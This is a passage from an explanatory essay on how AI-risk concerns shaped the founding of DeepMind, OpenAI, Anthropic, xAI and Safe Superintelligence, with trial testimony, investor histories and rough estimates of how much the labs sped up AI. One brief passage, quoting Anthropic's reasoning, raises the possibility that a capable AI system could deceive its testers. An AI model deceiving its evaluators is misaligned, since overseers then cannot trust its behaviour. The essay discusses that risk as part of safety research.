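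Accounts conflict on the date of the quarrel, which affects whether it could have led to OpenAI. Musk placed it in 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Isaacson's biography describes a heated debate between them at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens with a different birthday party, in July 2015, which Page attended. If they quarreled there, Altman had already proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to the plan, so the insult can only have made Musk more determined. If they quarreled in 2013, two years passed before anyone proposed a lab. The story was in print before Musk sued, so he didn't invent it for the trial, but the emails offer little evidence that the quarrel caused OpenAI by itself.

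Musk had a strong interest in telling the story this way. He wanted the court to remove Altman and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, and his case was stronger if OpenAI had begun as a mission to protect humanity from profit-seeking companies. He also owned a competitor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said it was ironic that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field. Musk claimed that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, but in the emails Altman is the first to propose it. Musk testified that he had deliberately chosen a charity, but in November 2015 he wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp", an ordinary for-profit company, alongside a non-profit.

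OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Neither point shows that Musk was insincere in 2015. He had been talking about the danger of AI for years, with no obvious benefit to himself, and he gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

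Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that it seemed hopeless. He also said that he and his co-founders believed no one person should control AGI. That principle helped him in court because it explained why they had refused to give Musk control in 2017. The 2015 drafts about keeping AI out of the hands of the few also support his account. Altman stood to lose his position at a company valued at $852 billion, and Musk's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination on former colleagues' testimony that Altman had lied to them.

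Brockman and Sutskever had money at stake too. Brockman agreed that his share of the company was worth close to $30 billion, though he had put in no money. He also disputed Musk's claim to have recruited Sutskever. Brockman said that Sutskever kept wavering and finally agreed in a text message to him just before the announcement. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion, testified that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Although he had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, his interests matched Altman's on that question.

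The judge said the trial depended on whom the jurors believed, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no decisive document. The jury never had to choose between the founding stories, because on 18 May its nine members found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

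### Other reasons to start a lab

Fear of Google's dominance has the best evidence among the rival explanations, since Altman named Google in his first email. Musk told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Savitt, arguing for OpenAI, also pointed to Google, telling the jury that Musk really cared about winning the AI race with it.

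This motive is hard to separate from the fear of superintelligence. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its winning would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was afraid that one company would control something more powerful than everyone else, whereas an ordinary competitor would worry about losing customers. That fear depends on taking superintelligence seriously, though not on having learned about it from any particular book.

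Peter Thiel may also have influenced Altman. He had funded both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, talked with Altman regularly, and pledged money to OpenAI when it launched. In his June email, Altman described Thiel as a part-time partner at YC who was by then "very involved". Thiel could have passed on Yudkowsky's ideas, an investor's view that DeepMind had been a good bet, or both. The 2015 emails contain nothing about what the two men discussed, so this influence is plausible but undocumented.

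There is more evidence for ambition, but most of it comes from two years later. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman in writing whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it affected his political goals. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked about those goals, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California. In August 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" By then the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and had seen their first big successes. In 2015 Altman was offering researchers less than they could earn elsewhere, and he planned for their financial upside not to depend on what they built. A wish to do something historic would fit the 2015 emails better than a wish for money, and someone with that wish could also sincerely fear AI.

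The chance to hire top researchers made the project possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone wanted it. Altman's argument in his email of 25 May depended on his sense that many of the best people would come. Without them, the project would have had almost no chance of beating Google, and by his own reasoning there would have been almost no benefit in trying.

Gregory writes in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI. This fits Musk and Altman fairly well, since both recorded their fears before May 2015. There is evidence that Brockman and Sutskever encountered the warnings, but much less that the warnings determined their choices. In his 2015 emails to Musk, Altman mentioned Google and the power of AI, but not Yudkowsky. Eight years later, Altman called Yudkowsky critical to the decision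 to start OpenAI, but the author he praised publicly in 2015 was Bostrom.

### Objections and replies

People who shared the founders' fears objected to their plan. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent writer in the rationalist community, published *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk and Altman had told an interviewer that they would make their work available to everyone, and that many AIs in many hands would keep any "Dr. Evil" in check. Alexander was more worried about a careless developer than a malicious one. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the testing, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers all join Dr. Good. If Dr. Good publishes his results, he loses that advantage, and the most careless person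 in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

Alexander's argument depended on two conditions. The first was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal intelligence to superhuman intelligence too quickly for anyone to share it widely or correct it. The second was that the control problem is hard. If nobody can control superintelligence, it makes little difference whether Google or OpenAI owns it, and the gap between g and n in the formula above shrinks towards zero. He conceded that the founders' plan made sense if progress was slow and control easy. He also suggested a kinder reading of OpenAI as "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by careful people to get ahead so that some safety research could happen at all.

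On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email that cited the essay to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous, so he thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

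Sutskever answered the objection about publishing by privately giving up the position that Altman and Musk had taken in public three weeks earlier. He didn't address the race. In March, Brockman took a milder position, telling a *Wired* fact checker that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. He still thought many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad one, but didn't claim to have all the answers. AI has since developed over years, and several companies now have models of similar ability, which is closer to what the founders expected than to a hard takeoff. It is still unclear whether anyone could control a system far more capable than people.

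In 2017 Hoffman objected to the race itself. He argued that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work if it came near something dangerous, but that a credible competitor took that freedom away. Each lab would trust itself more than the other, see the other hurrying, and cut corners to stay ahead. Altman's email left out this effect, the term r, and there is early evidence for it. In February 2016, two months after the launch, Musk was already urging his colleagues to give the company "a high sense of urgency" because DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published as part of its defence against Musk, that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year and an overwhelming hardware advantage. When a lab plans to make AI safer by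 building it first, nearly all of its work becomes capabilities work.

DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, saw it in similar terms. In a passage from Mallaby's biography quoted by Millicosm, he was angry that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard the company's plans at a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, then used what they learned to double-cross him. Hassabis had hoped for a single project, and he stood to gain from leading it. That project might have failed anyway, but OpenAI made it much less likely.

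Benjamin Hoffman wrote his essay in response to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which he called the funder's largest ever. The grant was more than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. It was also a large sum for the young lab, since Musk gave $38 million in total. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The year before the grant, he had credited *Superintelligence* with helping to change his mind about AI, so an organisation persuaded by warnings about AI was now helping to fund a lab that built it.

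Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, a fashionable lab would do harm by drawing money, attention and talent away from people working on the real problem. He was wrong about the relevance of the research, as the company's later models showed, so his argument about the race is the more important of the two. He added that he had talked with many people in the AI risk community and found nobody who would defend OpenAI's original conception as their own opinion.

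Open Philanthropy defended its support for OpenAI. It did not think the lab was short of money, but expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and from Karnofsky's influence on the lab's approach to safety. Hoffman himself acknowledged that OpenAI employed serious safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, who had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others. A commenter who had worked at a machine-learning startup said that colleagues there did take superintelligence seriously, but their models needed so much tuning that nobody could imagine one suddenly improving itself. The commenter said they expected researchers to become much more careful as superintelligence approached.

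Open Philanthropy's defence depends on what a board member could do in practice. The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, the remaining members fired Altman. He returned within days, and a new board replaced the one that had fired him.

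## Anthropic and other labs founded by people worried about AI

Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic early the next year. Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela president. The seven founders had much closer ties to effective altruism and to safety work than Musk or Altman had in 2015, and several of those ties were through the funder that had put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board.

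### The founders' earlier ties

Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed on its page about the $30 million grant to OpenAI that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whom he later married. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two labs most worth getting close to, and said it relied largely on its technical advisers for that judgement. It did not say whether those advisers included Dario Amodei and Christiano.

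The page also contains an early version of the reasoning behind Anthropic. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk, so it wanted to be involved with a lab that was advancing the technology. Four years later, Anthropic's founders reached a similar conclusion and started a lab. The page doesn't show that they got the idea from Open Philanthropy, and Amodei, as an adviser, may have helped Open Philanthropy develop it.

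The Amodeis' link to effective altruism began with charitable giving. By Daniela's account, Dario was a fan of GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, in about 2007 or 2008, before the movement had a name. He wrote a guest post for its blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a tenth of one's income. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, was the 67th. GiveWell's readers cared mostly about global poverty in those years, so these ties are weak evidence of what either of them thought of AI.

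The ties to safety work are more direct. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, another of the seven founders, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and others. It describes how an ordinary machine-learning system might do harm by accident. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to. The next year Amodei, Christiano and Tom Brown, also later a founder, published a method for training an AI on human preferences, with Shane Legg of DeepMind as a co-author. People watched pairs of short clips of the AI's behaviour and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the AI then trained to score well with that program. Developers later used the method to turn raw language models into chatbots.

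In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed both papers among its team's earlier work, along with GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, and research on "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power. Four of the seven founders had worked on the 2020 scaling paper. About half the list is capabilities work by the definitions used here.

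In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei was asked how Anthropic's products reflected its mission. He started with scaling laws, and said he could not overemphasise how unlikely the idea had seemed in 2019 and 2020. In its 2023 statement of its views, the company also argues first from scaling that AI will improve quickly, and then that this is dangerous. AI risk writing may well have made the founders afraid of AI, but their own experiments seem to have persuaded them that they had little time.

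### The first investors

In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had taken up the cause of AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, had invested in DeepMind and had helped to found the Future of Life Institute. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit, also invested. Other investors, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had no such background.

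Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round in 2022, when it had around 40 staff. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the best-known donor in effective altruism, led the round. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Tallinn has said that Bankman-Fried's side bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. If so, roughly 70% of the company's first $704 million came from a single group of effective altruists, who got no formal say in how Anthropic used it. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

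When people have asked why somebody afraid of AI would invest in it, Tallinn has said that his policy is, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have gone to venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. In his view, the founders didn't want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He conceded that having sympathetic investors might have helped the company recruit at first. He has a large financial interest in defending the investment, but he also consulted Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares around the time he made it, and he hesitated over whether it would signal approval.

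Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk on LessWrong for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn and Dai had read much of the same material and shared the same fear about AI, so the reading and the fear did not determine whether either of them would fund a new lab.

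### The case for training frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest account of the founders' reasoning. It starts from the claims that AI may match people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Someone could accept both claims and conclude that nobody should build such systems, but Anthropic argues that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems" and gives several reasons why smaller models are not enough.

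Some of the worst problems may not exist in small models. For example, a system might have to understand its own situation before it could deceive its testers, and nobody can study deception in a system too weak to attempt it. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a weak model's criticism isn't useful. A method that works today may fail on a model ten times larger, so researchers have to watch what happens as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it to others.

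The company then considers how hard AI safety might be. If it is easy, a careful lab does little harm, because catastrophe was unlikely anyway. If it is hard but solvable, the lab may find the solution and spread it. If it is practically impossible, the lab's job is to collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that other institutions can stop the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic thought its work would matter most in the middle case.

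A second argument, which Altman had already used in 2015, is that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it should be somebody careful. In a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful developers.

Together the two strands make a better argument than Altman's, because Anthropic doesn't have to win. The test for OpenAI was whether s × (g − n), the chance of being first multiplied by the gain in safety from being first, exceeded r, the risk added by a faster race. Anthropic can add a term for the good it does from second or third place:

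s × (g − n) + b > r

Here b is the reduction in total risk that comes from research other labs can copy and standards they feel obliged to match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful lab's has a 10% chance, but the careful lab has only a 10% chance of finishing first. That chance of winning lowers total risk by one percentage point. If the lab's published research lowers it by another two points, the lab reduces risk overall as long as it adds less than three points through racing.

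The argument for access to frontier models was strong in 2021. An outside researcher could pay to send questions to GPT-3 but couldn't look inside it, and only a few companies could afford to train anything like it. But this argument only supports having a frontier model to study. Selling the model, and then having the best one on the market, need further reasons. Anthropic justifies these steps by arguing that frontier models are expensive, and customers and investors pay for them.

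### The objection that another lab speeds the race

The main objection, which Benjamin Hoffman had already made to OpenAI, is that a credible competitor makes the others hurry. A competitor staffed by some of the people who built GPT-3 would raise r more than most. Anthropic conceded the danger in the same 2023 document, writing that it must try to avoid a situation where "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It weighed this against the danger that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working only on models far behind the frontier.

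Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It also planned to promise publicly that it would not develop models beyond certain levels of capability until it met matching safety standards.

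Some supporters took this to mean that Anthropic would never push the frontier forward. Moskovitz reportedly believed that it had an explicit policy against doing so. When a LessWrong writer raised this with employees, some answered that it had been a general priority for a time but never a commitment. The document's wording supports the employees, since Anthropic wrote only that it aimed "to be thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. But an investor could understandably have read more into it.

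The company's plans were already changing by then. In April 2023, a month after the statement, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had pitched investors on building a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic predicted in the pitch that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. If rivals believe a prediction like that, each of them has a reason to spend more and sooner.

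Keeping up with the frontier of AI capabilities became part of Anthropic's safety plan. Sam Bowman, who works on safety there, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". He said Anthropic could lose that access through too little computing power, a botched training run, or a missed advance in methods. He titled this part of the plan "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities". The reasoning is sound if the safety research needs the newest models, but it also means that almost any capabilities project at the company can count as support for safety.

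In September 2023 Anthropic published the safety policy it had promised, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon produced their own. Anthropic's defenders can fairly count this towards b. Critics replied that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it becomes expensive, and one regarded the third version of Anthropic's policy as a breach of the spirit of the first. An employee who joined in 2021 has said that he wrote down in advance which events would make him resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy, and that he had stayed because none had happened.

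The reply is weakest on the worst case. Anthropic wrote that a world where safety is practically impossible might look like one where safety is easy until somebody builds very powerful AI, so it should always act as though it might be in the bad world unless it had good evidence otherwise. But in that world each larger model is a step towards disaster, so the plan to learn by building larger models is hardest to defend. Anthropic's remedy is to notice in time and persuade everyone to stop. It would have to do this even though its revenue depends on continuing and it has belonged to public shareholders since 19 November 2026.

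Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, notes that Anthropic is the first dedicated frontier AI company to go public, and that its IPO filing warned that AI might end the world. Lawyers like such filings to list every risk, so the warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, although few companies have had reason to include this one.

The Hacker News commenter had a different complaint. He was less afraid of losing control of AI than of rich and powerful people monopolising it, and he mocked the idea that a company could work with the American military in the name of safety. OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to put AI in many hands out of much the same fear of monopoly. Anthropic's argument assumes that the choice is between more and less careful developers, so it is less persuasive to somebody who doesn't want a few developers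 to decide.

### What the founders have said about effective altruism

In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology, and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation.

Readers who knew the history found this hard to take seriously. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, had joined the company that January to work on safety strategy, though Anthropic did not announce the hire (Fortune, 2025). Luke Muehlhauser, once head of Yudkowsky's institute, had been on Anthropic's board. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that Anthropic set up to choose most of its directors. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith followed Karnofsky from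 Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, where his job was to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early summary of the ideas his old team had investigated: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

The founders' giving also fits the movement's ideals. According to Fortune (2026), all seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated at the time that each was worth about $3.7 billion, so the pledges would total about $21 billion. That estimate predates the IPO, and in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company.

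Daniela Amodei later gave a more careful answer that was closer to the record, comparing the relationship to that of people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways but aren't affiliated with it. Neither she nor her brother seems ever to have adopted the label publicly, and having once given to GiveWell doesn't oblige anyone to call themselves an effective altruist. But "outdated" was a strange word for a movement whose members had funded the company and helped to govern it.

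The founders had good reasons to distance themselves from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried had made the movement notorious, and political opponents used the association against Anthropic. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that when the Pentagon broke with the company in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of hiding betrayal behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The founders' reluctance to be associated with the movement is therefore poor evidence that the ties were weak, though it may be partly sincere, because many of Anthropic's fiercest critics are also effective altruists. One employee who identifies with the movement wrote that it influenced Anthropic vastly more than it influenced almost any other large firm, but vastly less than it influenced its own organisations. By November 2026 Nolan was describing an acrimonious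 split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He gave safety as a motive from the beginning. That spring he said that an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. The argument is weak, since scientists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments.

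There is better evidence of Musk's concern than this theory. He had been warning about AI for nearly a decade, and in August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on his own company and that Anthropic had lobbied to soften. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report alongside it, and researchers at rival labs objected. Musk also wanted to beat OpenAI, and his statements don't show how much each motive counted.

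Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and launched Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their announcement said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not interfere with the work. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

Sutskever's earlier conduct supports the stated motive. In his 2016 email he worried about a sudden leap to superhuman AI, and from July 2023 he co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control superintelligence. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power. His own lab's conduct is much harder to judge, because it released no product and published almost no research in its first year and a half. In November 2025 Sutskever moved closer to the practice of the labs he had left, telling the podcaster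 Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, since people find it hard to imagine a system they have not seen.

### Safety researchers as founders

Legg, Musk and Altman all feared advanced AI before they started their labs, but none of them had worked on making it safe. Sutskever began working on safety only after a career spent making models more powerful. Two of Anthropic's founders co-wrote one of the field's best-known papers on safety problems five years before starting the company.

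Anthropic's founders clearly had contact with AI risk communities, since they belonged to them or lived with people who did. DeepMind and OpenAI took their leaders from neuroscience, start-ups and mainstream machine learning, whereas Anthropic took experienced people from AI safety, a small field that was short of them. A critic can call that a loss to safety work. But the same people had already spent years building GPT-3 at OpenAI, and *Core views on AI safety* presents Anthropic's view that training models on human preferences was safety research all along, even though it also made them worth selling.

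## Whether the labs would have been built anyway

People who feared AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But those people sped up the arrival of powerful AI only if nobody else would have done the same work at about the same time, and there is a good case that somebody would have.

### The case that the labs changed little

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, trained a neural network called AlexNet that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. They needed graphics chips designed for video games, a large set of labelled images and a few improvements to the algorithms. AI risk writing contributed to none of these. According to a history by the software company Tag1, Google bought Hinton's start-up the next year, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to build an AI lab. Two of the world's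 richest companies were therefore hiring leading researchers before OpenAI existed.

In 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Gamers and other customers would have kept paying for better chips, and as computing got cheaper, more teams could have afforded a large experiment. Eventually one of them would probably have trained a very large language model, found that it worked and persuaded investors to pay for a larger one.

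William Kiely applied this reasoning to OpenAI in an online discussion in 2026, after reading Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. He at first rejected the claim that the AI safety community had in effect created the company, but came to accept much of it, partly because Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, had praised OpenAI's creation in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Kiely still thought that rivals to DeepMind would have appeared without the warnings. He argued that markets produce competitors, and that founders like to think well of themselves and would have found another noble reason, such as preventing a monopoly. Musk or some other billionaire might only have needed a different pitch. Kiely added that the timeline might have been different, which concedes the main point at issue.

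Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that hardly any inventor matters much. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office on the same day. Barnett and his colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If the hardware determined the date to within two years, the founders' motives can't have changed the date much.

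But OpenAI existed during those two years. Without it, the gap between affordable hardware and a trained model might have been three years or six, and we can't tell from the example. The essay's conclusion also suits its writers, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and who end by advertising for engineers. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replied that total technological determinism is false and that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Even if the strict version of the inevitability argument is right, someone can still make an invention arrive earlier, and a few years could matter a great deal if safety researchers need them.

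### The case that the labs mattered

Google and Facebook wanted neural networks for products such as image search and translation, but very few people were willing to pay for an attempt at AGI. In 2010, Hassabis had no other backer if Thiel refused him, and Altman's recruits in 2015 were joining a project that many researchers thought silly. A company that expects to build a general intelligence will try experiments that a company improving its translation service has no reason to try.

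GPT-3 was the most important of these experiments. When OpenAI announced it in May 2020, it was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Many people expected such an increase in size to bring diminishing returns, but it didn't. A reader asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, hadn't already done the same. Gwern answered that Google's researchers did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks become generally capable when they get enough data and computing power. Gwern described Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI teams, as too practical to spend so much on something so speculative, and said DeepMind expected to reproduce the abilities of the human brain one module at a time. Both could afford the experiment, but OpenAI had more reason to gamble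 on it because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

Ben Cottier came to a similar view in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his study of nine models for Rethink Priorities. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers they needed, but they seemed not to have realized that large language models were useful and improved predictably with size. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 itself, which took 23 months.

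DeepMind could not have built Gopher from nothing in the seven months after GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then gave the organisation an extra push. This is evidence against OpenAI's importance, but it doesn't show that an ordinary company would have filled the gap, because DeepMind got its first large investment through the Singularity Summit. Google Brain is a better test. It had no plan to build AGI, yet within about half a year of OpenAI's GPT-2 it had trained a transformer several times as large, so models were already growing for ordinary commercial reasons.

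OpenAI also probably did not get its faith in scale from AI risk writing. Gwern traced the idea to researchers such as Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sutskever, who thought that intelligence would follow from enough computing power. The warnings helped because they led to a company where people with this view could act on it. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, where he would have had more computers but colleagues who were more sceptical of the idea.

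### A rough estimate

In the earlier formula for acceleration, A = q × L, the time L that a lab saved splits into two parts:

A = q × m × s

Here m is the number of months before a substitute lab would have appeared, and s is the real lab's share of frontier progress. Suppose s is one half and m is 24. Without the lab, the field moves at half speed for 24 months and falls 12 months behind. Then the substitute appears and the normal pace resumes.

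With invented inputs of q = 0.3, m = 24 and s = 0.5, the writing would have brought AI forward by 0.3 × 24 × 0.5 = 3.6 months. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the other two at these values. The ranges are also invented, but an informed person could defend either end of each.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, chance that the writing was necessary | 0.1 | 1.2 months | 0.6 | 7.2 months |
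| m, months until a substitute lab | 6 | 0.9 months | 60 | 9.0 months |
| s, share of frontier progress | 0.2 | 1.4 months | 0.8 | 5.8 months |

Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer. The most important input is therefore m, which has the widest range of reasonable values in proportion to its size. Someone impressed by the telephone and the jet engine will choose a few months for m, while someone impressed by Google's failure to build GPT-3 first will choose several years. Knowing exactly what Altman read in 2014 would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. With all three inputs at their low values, the acceleration is less than four days, and with all three at their high values, it is 29 months.

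The formula leaves out several effects. OpenAI's researchers would have worked somewhere else, which makes the true s smaller than the lab's visible share of discoveries. But OpenAI also made its rivals hurry, and s should include the progress they made in response. Latecomers can also recover part of a delay, because chips get cheaper in the meantime and they can go straight to a larger model. If they recovered half of it, 3.6 months would fall to 1.8. A participant in a 2023 LessWrong discussion argued on these grounds that even a ten-year head start in aiming at AGI would bring it less than four years closer.

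Adding up the formula's results for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would also count some of the same months two or three times. Without DeepMind, there might have been no OpenAI to rival it and no Anthropic to split from OpenAI.

### Published estimates

Cottier made the most careful estimate, though of a narrower quantity: how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than experts would have expected just before its release. He worked from three figures. The average trend in the computing power used for training would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after its actual publication. The largest models often run about ten times above that trend, and allowing for this moved the expected date to July 2020, only two months after publication. A researcher who had trained large language models guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these figures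 weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He rounded this to 11 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17. He thought the second figure was closest to what he wanted to measure, and by that figure alone OpenAI was about two months early. He also guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either result, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

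Those six months are a rough guide to m for a single discovery. The estimate assumes that DeepMind, Google and everyone else were already working on language models in 2020, but without AI risk writing, DeepMind might not have existed. If there was a 30% chance that the warnings were necessary for OpenAI to exist, they brought GPT-3 forward by about three months in expectation, using Cottier's main figure. They may have brought AGI forward by less, if competitors would have caught up later.

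Another estimate came from an argument in early 2023 about ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that its release was equivalent to adding about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that total investment that year would be $200 billion to $500 billion. By those figures, the release raised investment by 2% to 5%. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training on human preferences that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, thought an increase of that size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

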